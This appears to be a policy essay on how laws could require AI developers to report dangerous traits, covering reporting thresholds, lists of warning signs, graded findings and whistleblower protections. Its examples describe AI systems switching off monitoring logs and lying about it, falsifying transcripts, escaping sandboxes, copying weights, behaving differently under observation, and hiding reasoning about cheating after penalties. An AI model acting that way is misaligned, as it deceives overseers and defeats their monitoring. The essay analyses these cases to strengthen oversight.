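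The Law Commission considered raising the standard to suspicion backed by objective grounds. Of the 40 respondents, 20 supported the change and 18 opposed it. London's Metropolitan Police argued that fewer reports would mean less intelligence, much of which it couldn't get elsewhere. The Commission accepted that a hunch may later prove correct or match somebody else's. It recommended more research before any change.

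Two further objections apply to AI. Developers often can't predict what an authority will do with a report, so they couldn't tell which standard applied. The most dangerous traits would also tend to prompt the heaviest response from the authority, so a standard based on that response alone could delay the most important reports. The formula allows for this by including M, but a developer may not give M its full weight. If the developer would bear all the losses from a needless report but only one twenty-fifth of the losses from a disaster, its own threshold would be 33%, not 2%.

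A better approach is to require less evidence for reporting a discovery than for acting on the report. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors use a lower threshold for ordering more tests than for starting treatment. Australia's *Privacy Act 1988* similarly requires a company to investigate when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a serious data breach, and to report the breach when it has reasonable grounds to believe one occurred. But the regulator may hear nothing while the company investigates, and Australian Clinical Labs' inadequate investigation delayed its report. An AI law could require a confidential report on reasonable suspicion and make the authority meet a higher standard before it restricts the model. F would then stay low for the developer, provided the authority kept the report confidential.

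## Which trigger designs could transfer to dangerous traits in AI systems?

Five designs from other fields could work for AI, but none is enough alone. A list of observable signs gives engineers something they can recognise, and a rule tied to the developer's own safety claims covers dangers that nobody thought to list. Graded status lets a company report before it is sure. A default to report when unsure and a limit on investigations make it harder to delay the report.

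### A list of signs that an engineer can see

An AI version of aviation's lists would describe what a model did, as it appears in the records, and leave aside what the model intended. Entries might include:

- An agent switches off, alters or gets round monitoring without an instruction to do so.
- A model tells its operators something about its own actions that the logs contradict.
- An agent uses a password or network connection that nobody gave it for the task.
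- A model copies its own weights, or tries to.
- People in an uplift trial do better with the model by more than a margin fixed in advance.
- A model finds an unknown weakness in widely used encryption.

The developer whose model switched off a log could match its four runs to the first two entries without deciding whether the model is deceptive.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) listed cyber and biological findings that developers could report to governments, including evidence that a system can break cryptography. That entry would have covered the discovery that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. But most of the entries name an ability, such as "social engineering", and somebody still has to decide how much of it a model needs before the entry applies.

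O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, found that many of the experts they interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. They warn that vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, for fear of being penalised for not reporting, or too little, for fear that a report will fall outside the law's protections.

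Even a definition that avoids intent can be hard to apply. The EU's code of practice, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others. A developer could argue that four false statements in 800 runs aren't systematic.

A list of reportable behaviours will miss any that nobody has seen before. Before the Hugging Face attack, few people would have thought to include agents falsifying their own transcripts. A list can also trigger too many reports. In Anthropic's test, recent models looked or tried to reach outside the sandbox so often that urgent reports of every case would be useless.

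One solution is to have two lists, with rare signs reported urgently and common ones counted in a periodic summary. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends a "deliberately low" threshold for including odd behaviour in reports on internal use, so that the reports contain possible warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment. A low threshold makes sense for a summary because each extra case adds only one line.

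A company that writes its own list of triggers can leave out whatever it would rather not report. In September 2026, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour after researchers revealed that its agents had taken over a German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Such a framework could still be a useful draft for a regulator.

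### Reporting a suspicion as a suspicion

No accepted test can confirm deception, so the health authorities' labels of suspected, probable and confirmed would work better for a specific behaviour that other people can check, such as "this version sometimes switches off its log and says that the log is running".

| Status | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Suspected | Records show a listed sign, and nobody has ruled out an innocent cause |
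| Probable | The developer has ruled out the obvious innocent causes, and the behaviour appears again in a test with a different design |
| Confirmed | An outside evaluator reproduces the behaviour, or it turns up in records of ordinary use with no innocent explanation |
| Not reproduced | Further tests find nothing, but nobody can explain the first result |
| Withdrawn | Somebody shows that the first result had an innocent cause |

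The fourth label has no equivalent in the Ebola rules, where a reliable negative test is enough to discard a case. A model may behave well because it detects signs of testing, so a clean result shouldn't be enough to discard an unexplained bad one.

The main drawback is that people may ignore the labels. A newspaper could report a "suspected" finding as fact, and a developer might then fight the label as hard as it would have fought the report. Keeping early reports confidential would help. Each status also has to apply to a particular version of a model, because a developer could otherwise make a small change and declare the old finding irrelevant. A new version could start as "suspected" if its predecessor had an open finding.

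### A default for doubtful cases

The EU's device rule, which makes manufacturers report when they are unsure, would suit an AI developer whose experts disagree about a strange transcript.

For traits, though, the default needs a factual starting point, or developers would have to report every model. For example, a report is due if a record shows that a log stopped and the developer can't tell whether the model stopped it. General worry about deception isn't enough without such a record.

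The authority also needs staff to sort the reports. O'Brien and colleagues cite the CyberTipline, the American hotline for reports of child sexual abuse material, as a warning of how reports can overwhelm the recipient. Getting someone to act on a report can also be difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to any visible response.

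### A limit on how long a company can investigate

The nuclear rule requires an interim report after 60 days, which would be too slow for AI without an earlier notice. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks after OpenAI's alert of 27 June 2026, while a 60-day deadline counted from that alert would have fallen on 26 August.

An AI rule could therefore require a short notice within a few days and an interim report after about a month. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* suggests a similar arrangement for severe AI incidents, in which companies report soon after discovery and add their investigation results later. A month is often enough because developers can repeat many tests in days, although an uplift trial with human participants may take longer.

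The clock should start when an employee reads the record or a monitoring system flags it, rather than when somebody completes a form, as under the nuclear rule. A company might also keep its investigation open until it retires the model, then close the case as irrelevant. To prevent this, an AI reporting rule could require the case to stay open until somebody has tested the replacement model for the same behaviour.

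### Findings that contradict a safety claim

In *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, Ortega (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, bases the reporting trigger on what a developer has claimed about its model. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose a threat to national security. The main claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, rests on narrower claims, each supported by test results. If the developer discovers an event that weakens any of these claims, it would have to report the event within 24 hours.

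For example, a developer might claim that its model can't meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity expertise intercept communications within critical infrastructure. If the developer later finds the model guiding a novice attacker through intercepting communications at an electricity substation, the claim is false and the developer must report the finding.

Ortega argues that this is easier to apply than the OECD's definition of a serious hazard, an event that "could plausibly lead to" severe harm. An employee who learns that someone plans to use the model in an attack on a water plant may not know whether severe harm is plausible, especially if no water engineer is on call. A developer with a safety case has already done much of that thinking.

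He compares this with nuclear power, where operators report failures of safety barriers even when no accident follows. Although nothing suggested that a meltdown was likely, an American nuclear plant reported in 2024 that a secondary containment structure, which helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, hadn't worked for eight hours.

Ortega also describes a hypothetical case. A developer that has claimed its safeguards resist jailbreaks discovers that an attacker has used its model to write targeted phishing emails to employees of an electricity grid operator. Six hours later, the developer telephones the government, which warns the operator. Twenty days after the report, with the danger over, officials begin an investigation. They obtain the attacker's full exchanges with the model and find a new jailbreak. They then order this developer, and any others whose safety cases overlooked phishing,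 to add it, and order developers to test future models against similar jailbreaks.

This trigger works well for the developer with the log. If its safety case claims that the model never interferes with monitoring, four runs contradict the claim, whatever the model intended. Congress took a similar approach to aircraft after the 737 MAX crashes.

Ortega acknowledges three gaps in the proposal. One is that developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible. He suggests that the government review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that cyber risk is acceptable. But broad claims bring back the vagueness the design was meant to avoid, since it isn't obvious whether switching off a log weakens a claim that risk is "acceptable". A law would probably need both broad claims to cover surprises and narrow ones to settle most cases.

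He also sets no standard for how much evidence "weakens" a claim. Stating claims as numerical rates would help. If a developer claimed that its model interferes with monitoring in fewer than one run in 1,000, four cases in 800 runs would clearly weaken the claim. Even at a true rate of one in 1,000, four or more cases would occur less than 1% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. If the developer had claimed a rate below one in 100, four cases in 800 would be consistent with it, and the government would have to ask whether that claim was acceptable.

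Finally, the proposal covers only models released to the public, though Ortega says it could in principle extend to internal use. It would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly notes that if disclosure depends on a release, some internal uses may never be reported. To cover internal use, a developer would need to write its safety claims before its own staff start using the model.

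The European code already contains a weaker version of this trigger. In each model's safety report, a signatory explains why it considers the risk acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions its reasons would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" those reasons. Examples include near misses involving the model or a similar one, and evidence that its tests don't predict real behaviour.

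But the signatory only has to complete the update in "a reasonable amount of time". It then has five business days after its own internal approval of the update to give the AI Office access. A signatory can therefore delay reporting bad news by being slow to approve the update.

### What the research proposals add

The five designs mostly determine what must be reported and when. Wei and Heim identify seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how far a risk must have developed, whether reporting is mandatory, who learns the reporter's identity, and what happens after a report is made. They compare American systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare.

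A study of reporting systems in nine industries leaves open whether AI rules should invite reports of any possible problem, list reportable events or set thresholds. In those industries, compulsory reporting generally applies to serious harm, while near-miss systems tend to be voluntary. That could be an argument for leaving AI discoveries to a voluntary system, but competition might make AI developers as reluctant to join as American railway companies were. Only 23 of about 800 joined when the railways copied aviation's confidential system. The study also leaves out consumer products and industrial chemicals, where American companies must report some hazards before anyone is hurt.

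GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara, responds more directly to the events of that summer. It recommends compulsory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also wants independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which data developers must keep, and more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something. The last of these would have helped Hugging Face to identify its attacker. He would also make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry. (His proposal to pilot a safe harbour concerns incentives to report.)

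These changes would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the earlier escapes. They would do less for discoveries made without an incident or near miss, such as an uplift trial showing that a model can help novices make a weapon. That finding would trigger a report only if it matched an entry on a list or contradicted a safety claim.

The two 2024 proposals covered discoveries from the start. Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to report dangerous capabilities and near misses to governments, outside experts and one another. Developers would receive information from others only if they contributed their own, which would give them a reason to take part. O'Brien and colleagues modelled their system on how security researchers disclose software flaws. "Finders" would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably in government, who would pass important reports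 to "defenders" who can act on them.

In one of their scenarios, a developer finds partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses in that infrastructure. A year later, an adversary with a similar model achieves little. The cryptography discovery of December 2026 began similarly, although the companies approached the government without a law or a coordinator to direct them.

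Some of these ideas have made progress. In March 2024, CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found no significant American legislative initiative on AI incident reporting. A 2023 executive order by President Biden already required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which covers dangerous capabilities, reached the House on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

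Outside finders are closer to having a legal role. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes that Illinois will require independent safety audits from the start of 2027. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill under which outside evaluators would report certain imminent risks within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Sharing between developers remains voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, but says it is unclear how the companies use the agreement.

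| Idea | Early proposal | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous capabilities | Kolt and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues | In a House bill; briefly required in part by executive order |
| Report near misses | Kolt and colleagues | In the same bill and in voluntary federal practices |
| Share findings between developers | Kolt and colleagues | Voluntary industry agreement |
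| Let outside evaluators report | O'Brien and colleagues | In two federal proposals; Illinois will require audits |
| Report what weakens a safety claim | Ortega | Partly in the voluntary European code |

### Where the analogies break

Drug regulators can search millions of reports for patterns. An AI authority would have too few reports to do this, because only a few companies build the most capable AI models, but it could read each report carefully. Anonymity would be hard to preserve, because the tests a report describes may reveal who ran them, as Kolt and colleagues point out.

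However, those few companies don't control all the dangerous systems. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. This worm adapted its strategy as it spread. People had also deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. A reporting duty on frontier developers won't reveal much about what happens outside those companies.

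An aircraft design can stay in service for decades, whereas developers replace or alter AI models within months. A two-year investigation could finish after people have stopped using the model. But all copies of a model have the same weights, so a finding about one copy applies to the rest, unlike a finding about one badly assembled pump. If the behaviour in the log example occurred at the same rate in ordinary use, a model that did a million tasks a day would switch off its log about 5,000 times a day.

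Models from different developers may also share weaknesses. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* treats serious misalignment in one company's model as evidence about other companies' models, because companies train their models in broadly similar ways. Matias and Zhang note that soon after the Hugging Face attack, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. An authority that receives a credible report should therefore warn other developers quickly.

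Causes are harder to establish too. Nobody can reliably explain why a model switched off a log in four runs and not in the other 796, the way a metallurgist can explain why soft steel might make a valve fail. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature. The European code requires a root-cause analysis in the final report on a serious incident, but a rule for discoveries should accept "cause unknown". Otherwise, developers will have a reason to invent a cause or never finish the report.

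Unlike steel, a model might also behave differently when an inspector is watching, so records of ordinary use are better evidence than another test that finds no problem. A published list of signs could make this worse if future models learn from it what their monitors look for. The authority could publish the signs and keep the technical details of monitoring secret, though it is unclear how much that would help.

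Unlike a report about a faulty kettle, a report on how a model designs a pathogen could harm the public if it leaked. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers share the most dangerous findings with only some government agencies. The first notice can also describe what the model achieved without explaining how, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their public statement on cryptography. The authority can then arrange a secure way to see the rest.

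### One finding, day by day

Suppose a law combines the five designs. A developer has 72 hours to send an initial notice after it finds a listed sign, and must send an interim report if it hasn't finished investigating after 30 days. Only the authority can lower a finding's status. The developer with the log might proceed like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | An engineer reads a transcript in which the model switched off the log and said it was running. She finds three more among the 800 runs, and the developer preserves the evidence |
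| 1 | Computer records show that the commands to stop the log came from the model's account |
| 3 | The developer sends an initial notice, and the finding is now "suspected" |
| 4 | The authority asks whether staff already use this version. They do, so the developer moves the log to a server that the model can't reach |
| 10 | The first team repeats its 800 runs and finds five more cases. A second team does 100 runs on different tasks and finds none |
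| 14 | The developer reports both results, and the authority asks an outside evaluator to design a separate test |
| 30 | The evaluator hasn't finished, so the developer sends an interim report that says when it will |
| 45 | The evaluator delivers its results |

The initial notice can fit on two pages. It identifies the model version, describes the four runs and the instructions the model had, and gives the total number of runs. It also states whether the model mentioned a test, which safety claim the result affects, and what the developer doesn't know. The developer doesn't have to state that the model is deceptive.

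The results on day 10 don't change the status. The second team's 100 clean runs prove little about behaviour this rare. The five new cases are also weak evidence, because any fault in the first team's test would have affected them too.

Suppose the evaluator does 1,000 runs in 50 new scenarios and sees the behaviour six times, in five different scenarios. The developer searches its records of ordinary use and finds three more cases. The authority marks the behaviour as confirmed and warns other developers to look for it. The developer corrects its safety claim and submits a plan to fix the model. On day 90 the evaluator tests the new version and does not see the behaviour, but the model may have become better at recognising tests. The authority therefore waits for another month of records from ordinary use with no new cases before it closes the investigation. The final report lists the cause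 as unknown.

The investigation could also end with a withdrawal. Suppose the evaluator notices that all nine cases happened when a disk was full. Each time, the logging program had shut itself down through the model's account, while its status page still showed it as running. The model had only repeated that status. The evaluator fills the disk with no model connected and gets the same result, so the authority withdraws the finding. The developer was still right to report the cases, because nobody could have known about the disk on day 3.

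If the behaviour doesn't appear in any of the evaluator's 1,000 runs and nobody finds a fault, the finding is marked "not reproduced". The authority can then close the file, but the developer must test the next version for the same behaviour, and the authority reopens the file if a new case appears.

The developer's head of risk can propose a downgrade, with the evaluator's opinion attached, and the authority decides and records its reasons. The head of risk shouldn't also run research or products. The European code recommends the same separation for the executive who monitors risk. Anyone involved can ask for an upgrade, since the developer has less reason to exaggerate a danger than to play it down.

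None of this works if the evidence has gone. act legal explains that the European Commission wants companies to keep records before a serious incident occurs, because early signals are often scattered and easily overwritten. In this case the developer should keep:

- the transcripts of all 800 runs, since the clean ones are needed to calculate a rate
- the instructions, test software and computer logs
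- the weights of the exact version it tested, stored securely
- the alerts from its monitors, and notes of any decision not to report

The European code sets a five-year period for keeping records of serious incidents, which seems a reasonable minimum here too. A small sample can't replace the full set. The code requires a model's safety report to include at least five random examples from each relevant test, plus any others that matter for understanding a risk. Five random transcripts from the 800 would include at least one of the four bad runs only about 2.5% of the time, so the authority would depend on the developer to point them out.

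The authority can then use the closed case to revise the list of signs. If it confirmed the behaviour, it could make the entry on monitoring more specific. If it withdrew the finding, it could keep the entry but tell developers to check for a full disk first. Every six months, it could review how many reports each sign produced and how many of those became probable or confirmed. It would narrow signs whose reports almost never reached either status, or move them to the periodic summary, and add any behaviour that had been reported only because it contradicted a safety claim. New regulations can take a long time, so the law could let the authority add a sign immediately for six months, and require a formal rule to keep it longer.

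## Would a reporting duty discourage developers from looking for dangers?

A reporting duty could discourage developers from looking for dangers if they can choose how hard to look. As Arnold and Llerena point out, a company has a reason to skip or weaken a risk assessment if the assessment triggers a reporting duty and the law doesn't specify how thorough it must be. The law can reduce this problem by requiring certain tests, letting other people report, and making reports less burdensome to send. Evidence from other fields suggests that both legal protection and enforcement increase reporting, but it reveals little about how hard companies look for dangers, and none of it comes from AI developers.

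### When not testing is cheaper

Suppose a company's new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous trait. A test costs $1 million and always finds the trait if it is there. Removing the trait costs another $5 million. If the company releases a model with the trait, there is a 20% chance of an accident that costs the company $100 million and does another $1 billion of damage to people it never has to compensate.

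With no duty to report, testing costs the company $1.5 million on average: $1 million for the test, plus a 10% chance of the $5 million repair. Not testing costs $2 million on average because of the 2% chance of the accident, so the company tests.

Now suppose the company must report the trait if it finds it, and a report costs $20 million in delays, official questions and lost customers. Testing then costs $3.5 million on average, while not testing still costs $2 million.

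| Rule | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Duty to report, and a report costs $20 million | $3.5 million | $2 million |
| Duty to report, and a report costs $4 million | $1.9 million | $2 million |
| Duty to report at $20 million, plus an $80 million penalty after an accident for not having looked | $3.5 million | $3.6 million |

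Under the second rule, the company saves $1.5 million by not testing but exposes everyone else to an average loss of $20 million. The last two rules make testing the cheaper choice again. One lowers the cost of reporting, and the other raises the cost of not testing.

A company can also keep testing but write down less of what it finds. If an engineer mentions a strange transcript over lunch instead of filing a ticket, an inspector may never be able to show when the company learned of it.

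Or the company can remove the visible sign without removing the trait. If the developer with the log trains its model until the log stays on in every test, the model may have lost the tendency, or it may have learned to show it only when it isn't being observed. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found something similar at OpenAI, described in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They penalised a model for writing in its reasoning that it planned to cheat on coding tasks. After enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

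The figures in the table are invented, and with some other figures a reporting duty would change nothing. Companies also have reasons to test that are unrelated to the law. They test a model's hacking ability partly because customers will pay for that skill. Customers don't want a model that deceives its operators, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage tests for deception than tests for hacking.

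### What other fields suggest

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012) presents a model in which companies investigate their products more when they are allowed to keep bad results to themselves. Compulsory disclosure gives consumers more of what companies know, but companies may learn less. Both rules have the same effect if companies must pay for all the harm their products cause, however careful they were. In the example above, a company with this liability would lose $22 million on average by not testing, so it would test whether or not it had to report.

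Data from real companies are harder to interpret. The Environmental Protection Agency received a great many overdue chemical studies after it capped the penalties for late reports, but it also threatened larger fines for companies that did not take part.

*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a later programme in which the same agency reduced penalties for companies that disclosed their own violations. Facilities were more likely to disclose if they had recently faced enforcement or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This is probably the most useful result for AI law, because it suggests that both enforcement and immunity encourage disclosure.

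In 2001 Denmark made reporting compulsory for its air traffic controllers and promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Reports rose from about 15 the year before to more than 900 in the first year. Because the duty and the protections began at the same time, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed to the increase.

After the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation, new legal claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters (Kachalia et al., 2010). This is some evidence against the fear that disclosing errors leads to more lawsuits, though claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

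All of these studies count reports, disclosures or lawsuits, and none measures how hard anyone looked. A rise in reports could mean only that people were sharing what they already knew. Drug companies are also a poor comparison, because they have to test a new drug before selling it in the United States, while AI developers can generally release a model without passing any government test.

### Requiring developers to look

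The most direct way to keep developers looking for dangers is to make some tests compulsory. An inspector can also easily prove that a developer skipped one by asking for the results.

The AI Incident Reporting Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives, contains no duty to test. The FRONTIER Act, also before the House, comes closer to imposing one. It would require large developers to assess whether each frontier model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and a federal official would set minimum requirements for their safety frameworks. But developers would choose the risk thresholds, and this part of the bill mentions capabilities but not tendencies such as deception. Representative Ted Lieu is also drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

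A company can run every test the law requires and still miss a danger. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. It gives the example of a model that consistently explained how to build bombs when people asked in Morse code, a flaw that testers discovered only after the model's release. If the law listed the required tests, a company could also train its model to pass those tests and do nothing more. A regulator could counter this by changing some of the tests each year without notice.

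The Morse code case also shows the limit of imputed knowledge, the consumer-product rule that treats a company as knowing what a reasonable investigation would have found. Most people today would say a reasonable developer would have tried Morse code, but few would have thought of it before the discovery. Imputed knowledge works better for evidence the company already has, such as an alert nobody followed up or a transcript nobody read. The FRONTIER Act's "reasonable belief" standard is a partial version of this rule, but it doesn't cover facts the developer would have learned by looking.

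The penalty for not looking also has to be large. In the example, it would have to exceed $75 million to make testing the cheaper choice, because the company would pay it only in the 2% of cases that end in an accident. California's SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation.

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers and their outside verifiers to keep each assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the secretary of commerce demand a company's records, but it sets no period for keeping them.

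A law could instead exempt whatever happens during tests from reporting. SB 53 does this for tests designed to elicit deception. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu introduced in July 2026, goes further by limiting reportable incidents to those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast. Such an exemption removes the incentive not to test, but regulators may never learn what the tests found. It might also have applied to the Hugging Face attack.

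### Letting outsiders look

A developer gains less from not looking for dangers if someone else will test its model anyway. Under the FRONTIER Act, an outside verifier would send its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had already identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It would also have broad immunity from lawsuits, which would make it easier to report problems but would reduce the legal consequences of missing them.

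The developer would still choose and hire its verifier, and a verifier that finds many problems may struggle to attract clients. The bill tries to limit this with conflict-of-interest rules. Until such a bill passes, outside checks depend largely on the voluntary White House accord, and President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

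Protecting a company's reports mainly encourages the company to disclose the dangers it finds. Independent researchers, who look for dangers without anyone hiring them, need a different kind of protection. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) notes that the terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage the work needed to find flaws, and that developers have targeted some researchers over their findings. A safe harbour for good-faith research would encourage researchers to look for dangers by stopping companies from suspending their accounts or suing them.

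### Employees who know what the company didn't report

Staff are often the only people who know that a company has found a danger or decided not to look for one. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared weren't illegal.

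SB 53 partly fixes this. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee in California is protected when reporting a violation of the act, such as a missing incident report. Employees responsible for critical safety incidents can also report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists, even if they have no proof and nobody has broken the law.

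| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but not contractors | Nobody | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of law; catastrophic dangers, if their work covers these risks | Anyone may report a critical safety incident, but without job protection | AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers |
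| Status | In force | House bill | Pending in Congress |

Leaving out contractors matters because AI companies often use them for red-teaming and evaluations. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a company with $500 million in revenue. The employee's right to sue is probably a stronger deterrent, especially because SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the employer. Retaliation is otherwise very hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated, and outsiders have no good way to check.

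Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to any employee who uses it, and brief the board every quarter. An employee who reports a danger may still be easy to identify if only a small safety team has access to the relevant information.

Suppose the company with the log decides not to report its four runs, and an engineer on the safety team disagrees. She can use the internal channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger. But if the company works out who she is and fires her, SB 53 protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the law. Four odd runs may not meet that standard, so her protection has much the same gap as the company's duty to report.

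The FRONTIER Act's sponsors dropped their June 2026 draft's whistleblower section, which covered employees and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. That is slightly too strong, because the bill would create a confidential channel that any member of the public could use to report incidents. But it wouldn't protect employees who use the channel. California's general whistleblower law might protect a Californian who reports a breach of the federal act, but it wouldn't help her colleagues in other states.

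On 19 November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published a summary of a revised bill that would keep more protective state laws in place. The bill's text had not appeared a week later. The separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act has also stalled. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

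### What a safe harbour gives away

A safe harbour lowers the cost of a report, and the one in the US House of Representatives bill H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is very broad. Nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative case. Federal, state and local governments also couldn't use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it. There are three exceptions:

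- Agencies may use the information to respond to, reduce or prevent a risk to national security or public safety.
- The government may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- The developer remains liable for the underlying conduct if somebody can prove it with information obtained independently.

The first exception is in tension with the ban on using reports to regulate. If the developer with the log reports its four runs, the secretary could presumably warn other agencies about the model. It is less clear whether an agency could order the developer to move the log out of the model's reach, because such an order would prevent a risk but also looks a lot like regulation.

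The third exception is less useful than it seems, because reports would also be exempt from federal, state and local disclosure laws. If the model later switched off a log at a bank and the bank lost money, the bank's lawyers could demand the original transcripts in court, since the developer didn't create them for the report and they aren't protected. But the lawyers would have to suspect that the transcripts existed, which would be hard because the report describing them is secret.

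Prosecutors would face a similar problem. If OpenAI had described its June alerts in a report under this bill, and the secretary had passed that report to California, the state's attorney general would have to get the same facts from another source before using them against the company. A company that expected an investigation might put its most damaging facts in a report so that investigators would have to prove they had learned each one elsewhere.

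Unlike the aviation systems in Europe and the United States, the bill has no exception for deliberate wrongdoing, so a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model would get the same protection as one that made an honest mistake. The restrictions also protect only the developer, so the engineer who wrote the report would have no express protection in a case against her.

A narrower safe harbour could protect the report itself but still allow the facts in it to be used against the company. It could apply only to companies that report on time and keep the evidence, and exclude wilful misconduct. Reporting would then carry more risk than under a broader safe harbour, and some companies might prefer not to look for dangers. Nobody knows how many, which is a good reason to pilot the protection before making it permanent, as GovAI's Kara suggests.

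### Who receives the reports

Companies will also worry about who reads their reports and how safely the government stores them. A description of how a model escaped its sandbox could help an attacker or a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the secretary to set up procedures to protect sensitive information, but also to tell ten congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or ongoing serious risk. Sharing a report more widely makes it more likely that someone will act on it, but also increases the risk of a leak.

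The recipient of a report needs the power to ask for more information and staff who can understand the report. The AI Incident Reporting Act would let the secretary issue subpoenas, question witnesses and investigate. The FRONTIER Act would give officials no comparable power to demand records about an incident, although they could order an extra outside assessment of one of the largest developers. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique of the bill, predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". California's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to LawAI, and the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law.

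The incentive problem is worse when the body that receives reports is weak. A company has more to lose from reporting if it expects officials to misunderstand the report, leak it or overreact. It also has little fear of being caught for failing to report if it expects them to ignore reports.

### Publish or keep secret?

The argument for publishing reports is that outsiders notice things officials miss. Arnold and Llerena observe that some of the most useful questions after the Hugging Face attack came from academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI's competitors. Publication also lets customers protect themselves and shows whether the authority is doing anything. When the Environmental Protection Agency stopped posting chemical-risk reports, campaigners had to sue to find out what it had received.

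The argument for secrecy is strongest for the methods used to find dangers. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that techniques for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. Secrecy also makes reporting less risky for developers, and a "suspected" finding that later proves false does less damage if few people have seen it.

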